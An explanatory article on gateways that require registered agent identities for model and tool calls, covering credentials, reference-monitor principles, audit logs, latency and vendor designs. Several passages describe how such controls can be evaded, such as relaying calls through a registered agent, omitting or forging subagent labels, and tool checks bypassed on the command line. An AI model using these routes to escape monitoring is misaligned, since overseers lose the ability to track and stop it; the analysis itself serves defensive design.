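# Gateways that require a registered agent identity for every model and tool call

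## What is an identity-checking gateway, and why put one in front of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and uses tools to carry out the answer. An identity-checking gateway is a server that sits between agents and the models or tools they use. It checks which agent is calling, refuses unregistered callers, and forwards and records the remaining calls. An organisation that runs many agents may install one because it cannot otherwise know how many agents are running, who is responsible for each, or how to switch one off.

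### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, describes the bare model as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) to a probability distribution over the next token. The model has no side effects and keeps nothing from one use to the next, so the program around it carries out any actions.

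Suppose a program pays invoices. It fetches an invoice from a mailbox and sends the text to a language model, along with a standing instruction (pay whatever matches an order) and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, in a fixed format, to look up order 4471. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This time the model returns a request to use the payment tool, with an amount and an account number. The program makes the payment and sends the confirmation to the model, which returns a message that the task is complete.

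That small job took three model calls and three tool calls. A model call is one request to a language model and its response. A tool call is a request to read from or act on another system, here the mailbox, the order book and the payment system. A gateway can intercept either kind of call, receiving the request before the model or the other system does. If it refuses a model call, the program has no next step. If it refuses the tool call to pay, the payment is blocked but the loop keeps running, so the agent may try something else.

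Agents used to need custom code for most of the tools they called. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), published in late 2024, is now a common standard for finding and calling tools. A team offers tools by running an "MCP server", and an agent can ask that server for a list of its tools and then call one by name (*Agent-First Tool API*, 2026). The protocol defines the format of a tool call but leaves open who may make it. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026) attribute most of their problems to that gap. The specification recommends OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person authorize a program to act for them within set limits, but it leaves the details to whoever builds the server. Some teams built full OAuth, some shared a single key among all callers, and some had no check at all because the server was "internal only". *Law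 at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that even with OAuth, each token covers one client on one server, and MCP offers no ready way to revoke permission across a chain of agents.

### Identity, registration and credentials

An agent identity is an identifier that an organisation issues to one agent, with a credential that proves the caller holds that identity. Someone must enter the invoice agent in a register, with a named owner and a set of permissions, before it receives a working credential. The agent presents this gateway credential with each call. For model calls, the gateway also holds a provider credential, which it presents to the company that runs the model. The agent never sees the provider credential.

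The agent's identity is separate from that of the person it works for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats authenticating the agent software as a separate task, so that a log can show which agent made a payment and which employee asked for it. The log should identify what Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls a "principal", the entity to which a system grants authority and hence "the unit of accountability". The paper allows several people to share one principal. If ten agents share one credential, the principal is the whole group, and a gateway cannot tell the agents apart or stop one without stopping all of them.

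### What the gateway is for

The simplest alternative to a gateway is a register that people are asked to fill in. Suppose a team builds a second invoice agent and forgets to register it. The agent can still read mail and pay suppliers, so nothing in ordinary use reveals that two agents are running while the register lists only one. A gateway would block the unregistered agent's first call. The team would find out within a minute and register the agent to get it working.

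Saltzer and Schroeder called the general form of this principle "fail-safe defaults". A mechanism should grant access only to those with permission, rather than to everyone except those on an exclusion list. A mistake in a permission list usually causes a refusal that somebody complains about, whereas a mistake in an exclusion list allows access and may go unnoticed for as long as the system runs. An agent missing from a voluntary register can still work, so the omission can stay hidden indefinitely. The gateway's list is correct because an agent missing from it cannot do its job.

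This holds only if the gateway also refuses calls when it is degraded. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts added delay, extra operational work and a single point of failure among a gateway's drawbacks, and asks operators to decide in advance whether calls pass or stop when the gateway is degraded. If they pass, unlisted agents can make calls during the outage and the list is no longer reliable. An organisation that wants the list must therefore accept that its agents stop when the gateway fails, and pay for spare capacity to make this rare.

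The gateway can also record who did what. Before Kumar and colleagues built a gateway for dozens of MCP servers, they could not easily establish which user had invoked which tool on a given day, and on whose behalf, because each server kept its own log in its own format or kept none. This becomes harder as more agents call one another. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) has the gateway attach one tracking number to a task at the start and carry it through every later call, so that an investigator can reconstruct the whole chain. He argues that without something like this, nobody can trace a harmful result back to the agent or the decision that caused it.

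The gateway also gives the organisation one place to stop an agent. In the deployment that Kumar and colleagues describe, someone had to write to the team behind every server in turn when an employee left, because there was "no single switch". An agent that has begun to pay the wrong accounts poses the same problem more urgently. If all its calls pass through the gateway, an administrator can revoke the agent's identity there and its next call fails.

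Vendors also cite these reasons when selling their products. Biometric Update's *Identity control plane emerges as next battleground for AI agents*, from June 2026, quotes the identity company Ping Identity on visibility into which agents exist, what they can access and who is accountable for them. These sales claims are decent evidence of what buyers ask for, but they provide hardly any evidence of how well the products work.

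### Where the design came from

Companies were putting API gateways in front of web services used by outside programs long before AI agents existed. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) *Agent-First Tool API* names Kong and Envoy as examples and describes them as handling rate limiting, authentication and routing. Language models added two more reasons to use a gateway, cost and key management. Model providers charge by use, and a company that gives every developer its provider credential cannot tell which developer incurred which charges or easily replace the credential after a leak. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a proxy that gives each developer a separate credential, keeps the provider credential to itself, and puts budgets, usage tracking and audit logs in one place. Such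 a proxy identifies people rather than agents. Anthropic's own version requires a developer to sign in through a browser, so an unattended program cannot authenticate. Agents on a developer's machine use that developer's session, so the proxy identifies two agents on one laptop as the same caller.

Agent gateways and MCP gateways identify the agent making a call. An API gateway checks a token for each user, while Roitman's agent gateway checks each agent's identity and the task it is carrying out. He also limits the depth of a chain of calls instead of the usual requests per minute, because one request from a person can trigger hundreds of tool calls within seconds. Kumar and colleagues added agent identity gradually. Their first gateway served only people, and their next also served unattended overnight automations. They later needed a log that named both the user and the agent. *GatewayBench*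 (2026), a set of tests for MCP gateways, describes them as ordinary company infrastructure, with several agents serving different departments and each connecting to its own set of servers. It also says that hardly anyone has evaluated these gateways.

Vendors are now merging the gates on model calls and tool calls into single products. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a commercial system that has an MCP gateway inside a general AI gateway and its own service for issuing agent identities. The security company Palo Alto Networks has bought the gateway maker Portkey for similar purposes, according to Biometric Update.

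### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out how to judge such a checkpoint half a century ago. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. He was concerned about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs of his own. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such a person. Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and the permitted actions in the cells.

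He set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since whoever can alter the mechanism can undo whatever security it provided.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

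The requirements are hard to meet together, as Anderson showed with a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, which ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could itself be considered the checking mechanism, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. Modern gateways have the same problem. Roitman's would also remove personal data, enforce budgets and keep traffic within approved regions, and each of these features adds code that someone has to examine.

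Saltzer and Schroeder restated the second requirement as "complete mediation", which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They drew two consequences that matter for agents. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Anderson had also assumed "positive identification" of all users at all times. Second, designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the answer may have changed.

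Li and colleagues apply Anderson's criteria to agents. They argue that rules written into a model's instructions meet none of them, so the monitor has to sit outside the model. Researchers usually put it at the tool call. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), for example, the monitor suspends each tool call, works out the state that would follow, and then allows or blocks the call. But there are many ways around a monitor placed there. When Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents, they found the checks inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused still went through on the command line. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds the gateway into the core of an operating system, reports gaps in its own coverage. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gateway checked all 123 paths from agent to system. A new count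 found 59 paths, with checks on 43, and the revised paper withdraws the claim. The gateway did check MCP tool calls, but six paths for system calls had no checks.

An agent's model calls seem easier to gate than its actions, because it may have dozens of ways to act but by definition returns to a language model for each next step. A gate on model calls is "always invoked" only if two conditions hold. First, every model call must pass through the gateway, which is false if the agent holds another credential for a provider or can reach a model on the organisation's own hardware. Second, every action must wait for a new model call, which is only roughly true, since a single response can start a script that runs for hours.

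In Anderson's table, a gate on model calls controls only the model's column. The payment system has its own column, and an agent that is allowed to consult a model may have no right to move money. So even if every model call went through the gate, the gate would determine which agents may keep working but would not, by itself, authorise any particular action they take.

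## What happens to a call between registration and the model's answer?

Redpanda, a data-streaming company, sells a gateway that checks both model calls and tool calls, and it documents the steps from the registration form to the log entry. Suppose the invoice agent's team wrote the program and runs it on the team's own server. Redpanda's *Set Up a Self-Managed Agent* (2026) covers this arrangement, in which Redpanda does not host the agent and can control it only through the calls the agent sends to the gateway.

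### Registration

An administrator names the agent in a form, and Redpanda derives a permanent identifier from the name. The administrator can't create the agent until they specify what it may call, by choosing at least one permission or linking a ready-made set. The invoice agent would need permission to use one model provider and to call the tools on three MCP servers, for the mailbox, the order book and the payment system.

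These permissions become an access policy, which the gateway applies to every later request. According to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, a request fails unless a "permit" rule covers it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides all permits. A request also fails if a forbid rule runs into an error. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, applied to each call. The form can grant access to all the tools on a server but not to a single tool, so an administrator who wants the invoice agent to read mail but never send it has to write that rule by hand in Cedar, a language for access policies.

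Redpanda also limits who can register an agent. Registration creates a policy, and Admin is the only built-in role that can write policies. A team that forgot to register its second invoice agent would usually have to ask someone else to do it. This is slower, but that person can ask what the agent is for. The registration form has no owner field. Redpanda records who created the agent and lets that person manage it, so an administrator who registers agents for ten teams becomes the recorded creator of them all.

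A built-in rule forbids every agent to issue or revoke credentials, including its own, or to lift a kill switch. No permit can override this rule. The invoice agent might start a subagent (a second agent that does part of its task), but it could not issue it a credential. If the invoice agent shared its own credential, the gateway would treat the two as one caller.

### From secret to token

At registration, Redpanda creates a service account, a login for a program rather than a person. The administrator generates a client secret for it. Redpanda shows the secret once and stores only a hash, which it can use to check the secret but not to recover it. The secret lasts 90 days by default. A command-line option can extend that, with no maximum. An agent can have up to ten active secrets at a time, so its team can deploy a new one before revoking the old one.

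The agent exchanges the secret for a short-lived access token, which it sends with every model and tool call instead of the secret. The agent's own code has to renew the token. Redpanda suggests doing so after about 80% of the token's lifetime.

### The model call

The developer routes an agent's model calls through the gateway by replacing the provider's network address in the agent's code with the gateway's. The request stays in the provider's format. Provider libraries expect an API key, so the developer supplies a placeholder.

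When the request arrives, the gateway checks the token and looks for a policy that lets this agent use this provider. It also checks that the organisation has enabled the requested model. Redpanda's *Connect Your App to AI Gateway* says that the gateway also checks the kind of operation. It forwards requests for model output, embeddings (numerical representations of text), token counts and lists of models, and refuses everything else. Budgets and content filters can also stop the call.

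If the call passes, the gateway attaches the organisation's provider credential, which does not identify the agent, and forwards the request to the provider. The gateway streams the answer back unchanged and records the call.

Redpanda allows one exception to this. With its passthrough setting, the caller sends its own provider credential, such as a Claude or ChatGPT subscription token, along with a Redpanda key. That credential may also work without the gateway.

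Tool calls carry the same token and go to a separate gateway address for each MCP server. Any registered agent may connect to a server and list its tools, but calling a tool requires a further grant. That grant must belong to the employee the agent is acting for, or to the agent itself if it is running on its own.

In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, PayPal engineers Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar path through a gateway the company built for its own use. The gateway first holds the whole request, because the model's name is in the body. It authenticates the caller, looks up the model and decides whether the caller may use it. It fetches the provider credential only if the call passes this access check. It then checks spending and call rates before sending the request on.

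### A refused call

The unregistered invoice agent has no secret to exchange for a token, so the gateway rejects its model call with status code 401, the standard web response to a caller that has not proved its identity. The request never reaches the model, and the agent's program receives an error instead of the next step.

A registered agent can also get an error from Redpanda's gateway:

- A 403 code marked "model_not_allowed" means that the organisation has not enabled the requested model. Other 403 replies cover a missing permission, a disabled provider or an operation that the gateway does not forward.
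- A 404 code means that the address contains the name of a provider nobody has configured.
- A 429 code can mean that the agent has used up its budget. The gateway words this reply in the provider's own format for "too many requests", and adds the name of the budget and the time it resets.

The status code affects what the agent does next. Redpanda tells developers to wait and retry after a 429, so an agent that has spent its budget may wait and then resume by itself. An agent that receives a 403 has no reason to expect a later retry to succeed.

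PayPal's gateway sends the same "model not found or not available" reply whether the model doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to use it, so nobody can discover an unreleased model by guessing names. However, a developer who gets this reply can't tell whether they mistyped the model's name or were refused access. Operators can find the actual reason in the server's logs.

### What other gateways require

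Redpanda's gateway admits people as well as agents. An employee can create a personal API key, which lasts 30 days by default but can be set never to expire. Any program that uses the key acts with the employee's identity and permissions. Redpanda's command for starting coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex creates one of these keys for the session, so the log attributes the agents' calls to the employee. An organisation that wants every call to carry an agent's own identity would have to restrict these keys.

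Google's gateway issues an identity to each agent and also keeps a registry, which lists the destinations agents may connect to rather than the agents themselves. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that Alibaba Cloud runs for tool calls, where the caller's identity determines which tools it can find and use.

| Gateway | Calls it checks | Who or what the operator registers | Default for an unlisted caller or destination |
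|---|---|---|---|
| Redpanda AI Gateway | Model and tool calls | Agents, model providers and MCP servers; employees can use personal keys | Refused unless a policy permits the call |
| Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* | Model and tool calls | Agents, tools, MCP servers and other endpoints | Blocked, but an administrator can allow unregistered servers and tools |
| Anthropic's Claude apps gateway | Model calls | Developers, who sign in through a browser | An unattended program cannot sign in |
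| PayPal's gateway (Sasidharan and colleagues) | Model calls | Employees, business applications and internal platforms | Caller refused; unlisted model reported as not found |
| Alibaba Cloud's gateway (Li, Song and colleagues) | Tool calls | Client identities and tools | Caller can find and call only the tools that policy allows it |

Li, Song and colleagues list Amazon's AgentCore Gateway among commercial products that support MCP, and the identity company Okta also offers a gateway for tool calls.

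By default, Google Cloud blocks every connection unless a policy links the agent's identity to an approved destination. The same policy system allows exceptions for unregistered destinations. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* shows that a rule can name an unregistered host as its target, so an administrator can let the invoice agent reach one outside website without adding that site to the registry. The call still passes through the gateway, but the registry no longer lists everything that agents can reach. Google's outbound gateway intercepts traffic to foundation models as well as tools.

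The agent's identity also depends on a setting. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* warns that an agent deployed without the agent-identity option falls back to a default service account. The agent also disappears, without warning, from the menu administrators use to write one kind of policy. Several agents deployed this way could look like one caller in the log, and no deployment error would alert the team.

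An installed gateway does not necessarily block any calls. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* tells customers to start in an audit-only mode, register all their components, write the policies and only then turn on enforcement. PayPal similarly logs what a new spending limit would have blocked before enforcing it. This is sensible because a mistake in a new rule could stop hundreds of programs at once. During the trial period, though, the unregistered invoice agent keeps working, and the organisation learns of it only if somebody reads the log.

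### What the gateway records

A gateway can record the calls that pass through it without any help from the agent. Redpanda's *Review the Audit Log* lists the fields in an entry, including the time, the agent, the person it acted for, the operation, the provider or tool it tried to reach, the outcome and the policy that decided it. The gateway logs refused calls too. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, an investigator can find the payment call, the identity behind it and the policy that allowed it. The gateway also adds up each agent's tokens, cost and delays with no extra code in the agent.

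Redpanda cuts the text of a captured request or response at 16 KiB, or roughly 16,000 characters. Agents send long requests because each one repeats the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. In tests by Li, Song and colleagues, the descriptions of 120 tools alone took more than 56,000 tokens on every model tested. A log entry for an agent with that many tools may therefore contain little of the exchange that an investigator wants to read. Redpanda may also redact or omit captured text, and the log page can be present in a deployment where audit recording is not active.

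A transcript shows the model's turns and tool calls in order, so a reader can follow a task from start to finish. Redpanda assembles transcripts only from trace records that the agent exports. If the invoice agent exports none, its transcript page stays empty, although its calls still appear in the audit log and in the bill. The agent also supplies the identifier that groups records into one conversation, and the text of prompts and answers appears only if the agent's code captures it. Because a badly written or malicious agent may leave out steps, an investigator would have to check the transcript against the gateway's log. The gateway emits its own traces automatically, as does any Redpanda-hosted agent that records transcripts, but an agent on a customer's server needs its own exporter.

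Neither record covers what happens between calls. If the model's answer leads the invoice agent to run a script on the team's server, the gateway's log can include the answer but has no entry for the files the script changed.

A gateway for model calls can at least detect which tools the model requested. PayPal's gateway reads these requests from the model's answers and compares them with the tools the program offered. PayPal uses the comparison to save money by telling employees which tools they keep listing but never use. The comparison would also help an investigator, though a request for a payment tool does not prove that the program made a payment.

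Logs can also lose entries. PayPal's gateway originally placed its usage records in an in-memory queue, and Sasidharan and colleagues report that records vanished without notice when the queue filled up, a server shut down or a caller disconnected early. PayPal moved the records to the log of the proxy that handles the connections, which writes an entry even for refused and interrupted calls. A proxy crash or the failure of a whole machine can still lose a few seconds of entries. Each record includes the user or application, the model, the tokens and the cost. Other products keep more of the content. Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* lists request and response payloads along with token usage.

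### The cost of the extra hop

In published measurements, gateways delay a simple call by a few milliseconds, but nearly all of these measurements come from people who built or run the gateway they tested. PayPal's engineers tested theirs with a simulated model that always answered in 110 milliseconds. On two small servers handling 2,257 requests a second, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per call, and at most 11 milliseconds to 99% of calls. Halving the load changed neither figure, and no request failed.

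The test did not time the handling of the model's answer. All the simulated users also shared one credential, so the gateway could reuse a stored identity check instead of repeating it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of shortcut. *Securing the Agent* (2026) gives some idea of how much time it saves. The paper reports on a system that checks permissions before searching a company's documents. The checks added about 19 milliseconds. The round trip to the authentication server, which establishes who is calling, took 14 of those, and evaluating the policy, which decides what the caller can do, took less than 1.

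Tool calls can take longer because some MCP servers store session data. Every request in a session must then reach the same copy of the server, and the gateway has to track which copy that is. Li, Song and colleagues measured the delay on Alibaba Cloud's gateway, in a vendor's test of its own system. Without sessions, the gateway took about 2.8 milliseconds on average, however many copies of the gateway were running. Running more copies protects against an outage, but with sessions it raised the average from 4.6 milliseconds on one copy to 16.3 on four, where the slowest 1% of calls took more than 55. The increase came mainly from calls that reached a gateway copy without the session's details, which then had to be fetched from a shared store.

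For an agent these delays are still small. If the gateway delayed each of the invoice agent's three model calls by 11 milliseconds and each of its three tool calls by 56, the whole task would take about a fifth of a second longer. *Securing the Agent* reports that a single answer from a model reached over a provider's API takes 3 to 7 seconds, so the three answers would take 9 to 21 seconds and the gateway would add roughly 1 or 2%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different systems, but the real delay would have to be many times larger before a user noticed.

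When an organisation runs its own models on powerful hardware, a gateway may reduce throughput more than it slows individual requests. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) compares requests sent straight to a model server with requests sent through a web gateway. With the larger set of graphics processors and the heaviest load, the gateway completed 27.0 requests a second, about 7% fewer than the 28.9 completed by the direct route. With the smaller set, the gateway completed slightly more, at 12.6 against 11.8. The paper tentatively suggests that the gateway's small delay eased the queue at an overloaded server. It also concludes that the gateway was beginning to limit throughput once there were enough processors to keep up.

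Outages are another drawback, because PayPal's gateway refuses calls when its checks are down. The company reports 99.999% availability for the gateway by its own measure, which would mean about five minutes of downtime a year. It presents this as a past result rather than a commitment.

### Features that break on the way

Compatibility looks like a bigger practical problem than delay. A gateway that lets one program use models from several providers has to translate between their formats, and a field that exists in only one format can get lost. PayPal's engineers ran into this with Google's Gemini, which attaches a signature to each tool request and needs it back on the next turn. Some agent programs discard fields they do not recognise, so the next turn would fail. PayPal's gateway hides the signature inside the tool request's identifier, which the programs have to return unchanged, and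 restores it before calling Gemini again. When two formats are similar, the gateway rewrites only the outer part of the message, because converting it to the gateway's general format and back might drop features such as extended thinking and cache control.

Content filters can also interfere with a task. If the gateway masks dates of birth before a prompt leaves the company, the model cannot apply a rule about age. PayPal's gateway can instead replace each sensitive value with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the answer, but it then has to process the answer too, which its simpler path avoids.

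A call sent through a gateway can easily lose the provider's caching discount, and the loss can be expensive. Providers charge less for a prompt whose opening they have recently processed, which benefits agents because they resend the same opening on every turn. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) offers one of the few outside measurements, covering commercial services that relay calls to model providers. In one test, the provider's own service reported 67,705 cached tokens out of about 139,000 input tokens, while five of the relay services reported none. One of them charged 63% more than expected. These services are third-party resellers, not company gateways with agent registers, and the cause of the missing cache can't be seen from outside. A well-designed gateway can improve caching. PayPal's gateway adds the cache markers itself,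 and by PayPal's own count, up to 96% of prompt text came from the cache in its best workloads.

Redpanda avoids most translation problems by forwarding each provider's own format, but this limits it to a short list of permitted operations. The gateway refuses file uploads, fine-tuning and batches, among others. Redpanda explains that such a call would use the organisation's provider credential, could affect the whole account, and doesn't specify a model for the gateway to check. So the invoice agent could not submit a night's invoices through the gateway as a single batch. For these operations, Redpanda advises calling the provider directly, which requires giving some program a provider credential that works without the gateway.

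## How does the gateway know which agent is calling?

A gateway has to identify an agent from the request and the identifying material sent with it, because it can't see the program at the other end of the connection. That material may be a bare name or a certificate that a platform issued after inspecting the running program. Someone else could produce any of these proofs and impersonate the agent, but the kinds of proof differ in how many people and programs could do so.

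### Five kinds of proof

The weakest proof of identity is a name the agent supplies itself, usually in a header (a labelled line sent with a web request). Any program that can reach the gateway can write "invoice-agent" there. Such names are useful for splitting a bill among honest teams, but the gateway can't rely on them to decide whom to refuse.

A shared key shows only that the caller has a copy of it. Any program that shares the key can pass as the invoice agent, and so can anyone who finds the key in an old configuration file.

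If a gateway receives a token issued to one agent, the caller is either that agent or someone who copied the token. An ordinary OAuth access token is a "bearer" token, which works for anyone who presents it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, list ways such tokens have leaked, including Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. The caller also reveals its token to every server it calls, and a malicious server can try the token elsewhere. A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token, but someone who steals the client secret can use it to fetch new tokens until the secret expires.

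DPoP, a standard by Fett and colleagues, makes a copied token useless by itself. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one, and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The issuing server ties the token to that public key. The agent must then sign a new proof for each request, covering the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving server refuses the call if the signature doesn't match the key. Mutual TLS does a similar job inside the encrypted connection, where the caller and the server each prove that they hold the private key for their certificate.

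Even with DPoP, an attacker can pass as the agent in two ways. First, any code running inside the agent's program can use the private key just as the agent does. Fett and colleagues, who had hostile code in web browsers in mind, see no likely defence at this level except keeping such code out. That is harder with an AI agent, which may write and run a harmful script after reading a malicious document. Second, someone who steals the client secret can generate a new key pair and obtain a token tied to it. DPoP shows only that the party using a token is the party that obtained it, so some other check must establish who that party is.

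For the strongest proof, the platform checks the running program before it issues an identity. SPIFFE is an open standard for identities of this kind, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the steps:

1. An administrator registers an identity together with the properties a program must have to receive it, such as its user account, its file path, or its service account in Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across many machines).
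2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it can present an identity document, which the central SPIRE server checks with Amazon.
3. When the invoice agent asks for its identity, the helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
4. The helper compares these with the register and hands over the certificate for the matching entry.

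The agent needs no secret of its own to start this process, so its developers have none to leak. But any program with the registered properties gets the same identity. The consultancy Encryption Consulting warns that if these properties are too broad, any program on an approved machine can claim any identity registered for that machine. If the entry specified only a user account, the second invoice agent would pass as the first when both ran under that account. The properties also describe how a program was started, not the instructions it gives to a model, so two agents that run the same program with different instructions could match the same entry.

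For calls that an agent sends out, Google Cloud gives the agent a SPIFFE identity and by default protects it with both mutual TLS and DPoP. When an outside client, such as a coding tool on a laptop, calls an agent through Google's gateway, Google relies on whatever client identity or user credentials the client passes, so the proof of who is calling can be weaker.

### One credential behind many identities

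Microsoft Entra ID is a directory where organisations keep the accounts of their employees and programs. It gives each agent an identity but no credential. Microsoft uses the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent" that five sales teams deploy. Each deployment gets its own identity, and all five identities come from one template, called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the five identities.

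Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes the two exchanges a program needs to obtain a token. The program first presents the blueprint's credential and names the child agent it wants to act as, such as the North America agent, and Entra returns an intermediate token. The program then presents that token as the North America agent's proof of identity and receives a second token, which names that agent as the caller and works for one target service.

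The scheme makes administration easier because one rule can cover every sales assistant and an administrator can disable them all at once. It also blocks a known attack on ordinary application accounts, in which an attacker hijacks an account by adding a new secret to it. The attack doesn't work on an individual agent because Entra accepts credentials for these agents only on the blueprint.

However, whoever controls the blueprint can obtain a token for any agent identity created from it, up to 250 in each tenant (one organisation's separate directory). Datadog Security Labs points out that this risk extends across organisations, because a software company can publish a blueprint for its customers to install. Each customer's agent identities then depend on how well that company protects the blueprint. An ordinary application has one identity per tenant, so compromising one would expose fewer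 accounts.

The security firm Compass Security investigated who can get that control. It ran roughly 460 tests of administrative roles, ownership and software permissions, and 60 of the attempted actions succeeded. Blueprint owners and two built-in administrator roles could carry out every action Compass tried on the blueprint, including adding credentials. Each agent can also have a sponsor, whom Microsoft describes as the person or group accountable for it, but in these tests sponsors could only add more sponsors. An investigator who looks up an agent's sponsor may therefore find someone with no control over the agent. A blueprint owner can act as all of the blueprint's agents, and that owner's account may have been left unprotected.

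Compass Security also found that an installed blueprint can always create new agent identities in a tenant, even when no administrator has visibly granted that permission. The new agents can inherit permissions that don't appear on their entries, so an administrator who looks up one agent may underestimate what it can do. Compass did this research in about two weeks, and some details may no longer hold because Microsoft is still changing the product.

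A token in the North America agent's name shows the gateway that someone with access to the blueprint's credential requested it. If all five deployments hold a copy of that credential, any of them can impersonate the others. They are properly separate only if another service holds the credential and gives each deployment just its own tokens.

### What counts as one agent

An organisation could give an identity to the invoice agent as a program, to each copy running on a server, to each session a copy works through (perhaps one for each batch of invoices), or to each subagent started during a session. Redpanda registers the program, while Microsoft's example has an identity for each deployment. SPIRE gives the same identity to every process that matches an entry, so three copies of the invoice agent running under the same service account would share one.

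If all three copies share one identity, the gateway's check can't show which copy paid the wrong supplier. Giving every subagent its own identity would fix this, but then something has to create and remove register entries as fast as subagents start and stop.

Claude Code is an example of how poorly a gateway's register can match the agents that are running. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, its requests carry a session identifier in a header. Requests from a subagent add an agent identifier and, if another subagent started that one, a parent identifier. A gateway can use these to work out which agent started which. Claude Code gives a subagent a new identifier each time it starts. Only "teammates", the named members of an agent team, keep theirs when they reconnect. The credential on the requests normally belongs to the developer.

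Suppose an organisation goes further and registers one coding agent with its own gateway credential. The agent splits a large job among 50 subagents, then later stops them all and starts 50 new ones.

| Where an administrator looks | First batch of subagents | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 1 agent | 1 agent |
| Credential on the calls | 1 caller | 1 caller |
| Subagent identifiers in the log so far | 50 | 100 |
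| Agents actually running | 51 | 51 |

The gateway receives all these calls and could refuse them by rejecting one credential. It can also use the agent header to calculate what each subagent cost, as Anthropic suggests. But 50 of the 51 running agents have no entry in the register and no owner or permissions of their own. The gateway can identify them only by labels that Claude Code generated when it started them.

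These labels are also the weakest of the five kinds of proof, because the program making the call writes them. A modified copy of Claude Code could leave them out, making 50 subagents look like one agent, or add labels for 500 subagents that don't exist. The log is therefore good evidence of what a copy did only if that copy labeled its calls accurately.

Registering an identity for each subagent would soon run into practical limits. In Entra, a coding agent that created 50 identities per session would reach its blueprint's limit of 250 after five sessions unless something deleted the old ones. For short-lived subagents, it probably makes more sense to register the main agent, keep the subagents' labels in the log as unverified detail, and hold the main agent's owner responsible for everything done with its credential.

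### Calls made for someone else

No credential can prove that the agent presenting it originated the request. Suppose the gateway refuses the unregistered second invoice agent, but that agent can reach the first one over the office network. It sends its prompts to the first agent, which adds its own token to each, forwards them to the gateway, and passes back the model's answers. The gateway's checks all succeed, because the token is genuine, the right private key signed the request, and SPIRE identified the right program. The second agent can therefore use the model without appearing in the register.

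A team might build such a relay without malice because it is tired of waiting for an administrator. A customer who resells access to a hosted model does much the same on a larger scale. At the gateway, the relay looks much like the 50 subagents, which also reach the model through one registered agent. The main difference is that the registered agent started the subagents.

A sudden jump in calls doesn't prove that other agents are using an identity through a relay, because an agent that has just started 50 subagents produces the same jump. A budget limits how much work can pass through one identity but doesn't show how many agents are doing it. Reviewing a program's code before registering it helps a little more, since the relay has to run somewhere, but an agent that can run commands could start a relay while its own code stays unchanged. The identity on a call therefore establishes who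 should answer for it, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from a principal, but not which program wrote the request.

### The person behind the agent

Okta raises the related objection that a gateway authenticates a key, not a person. In its example, an employee called Charlie asks a salary-lookup bot for his own salary and gets it. He then asks for Alice's and gets that too, because the bot uses the same key for every employee. Okta argues that a correct decision requires knowing what the agent may do, what the employee is entitled to, and what the salary system's policy allows. In Okta's view, a gateway has information about only the first of these at best.

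If the bot used Charlie's token in place of its own key, the salary system could identify Charlie but not the agent he was using, so it could not block a faulty agent without blocking him too. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) distinguishes two ways to use OAuth token exchange, a procedure in which a program trades one token for another. In "impersonation", the new token names only the user, while in "delegation" it names the user as the subject and the agent in a separate field for the acting party. With both names, the salary system can allow finance staff to read records through one approved agent and refuse all other requests.

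Okta's product issues a short-lived token of the second kind after one server checks the agent and another checks the person. This would stop Charlie from seeing Alice's salary, because he isn't entitled to see it, regardless of what the bot is allowed to do for other people.

Token exchange answers the objection well, but it also undercuts Okta's claim that better gateway configuration can't close the gap, because Trent puts the exchange at the gateway. When an agent acts for an employee, Redpanda's gateway already uses that employee's permissions to decide which tool calls to allow. Okta's criticism fits gateways that hand out long-lived keys, and Okta sells the alternative. The criticism also matters less for model calls, because the model provider receives the organisation's credential whoever is asking and has no salary records to keep from Charlie.

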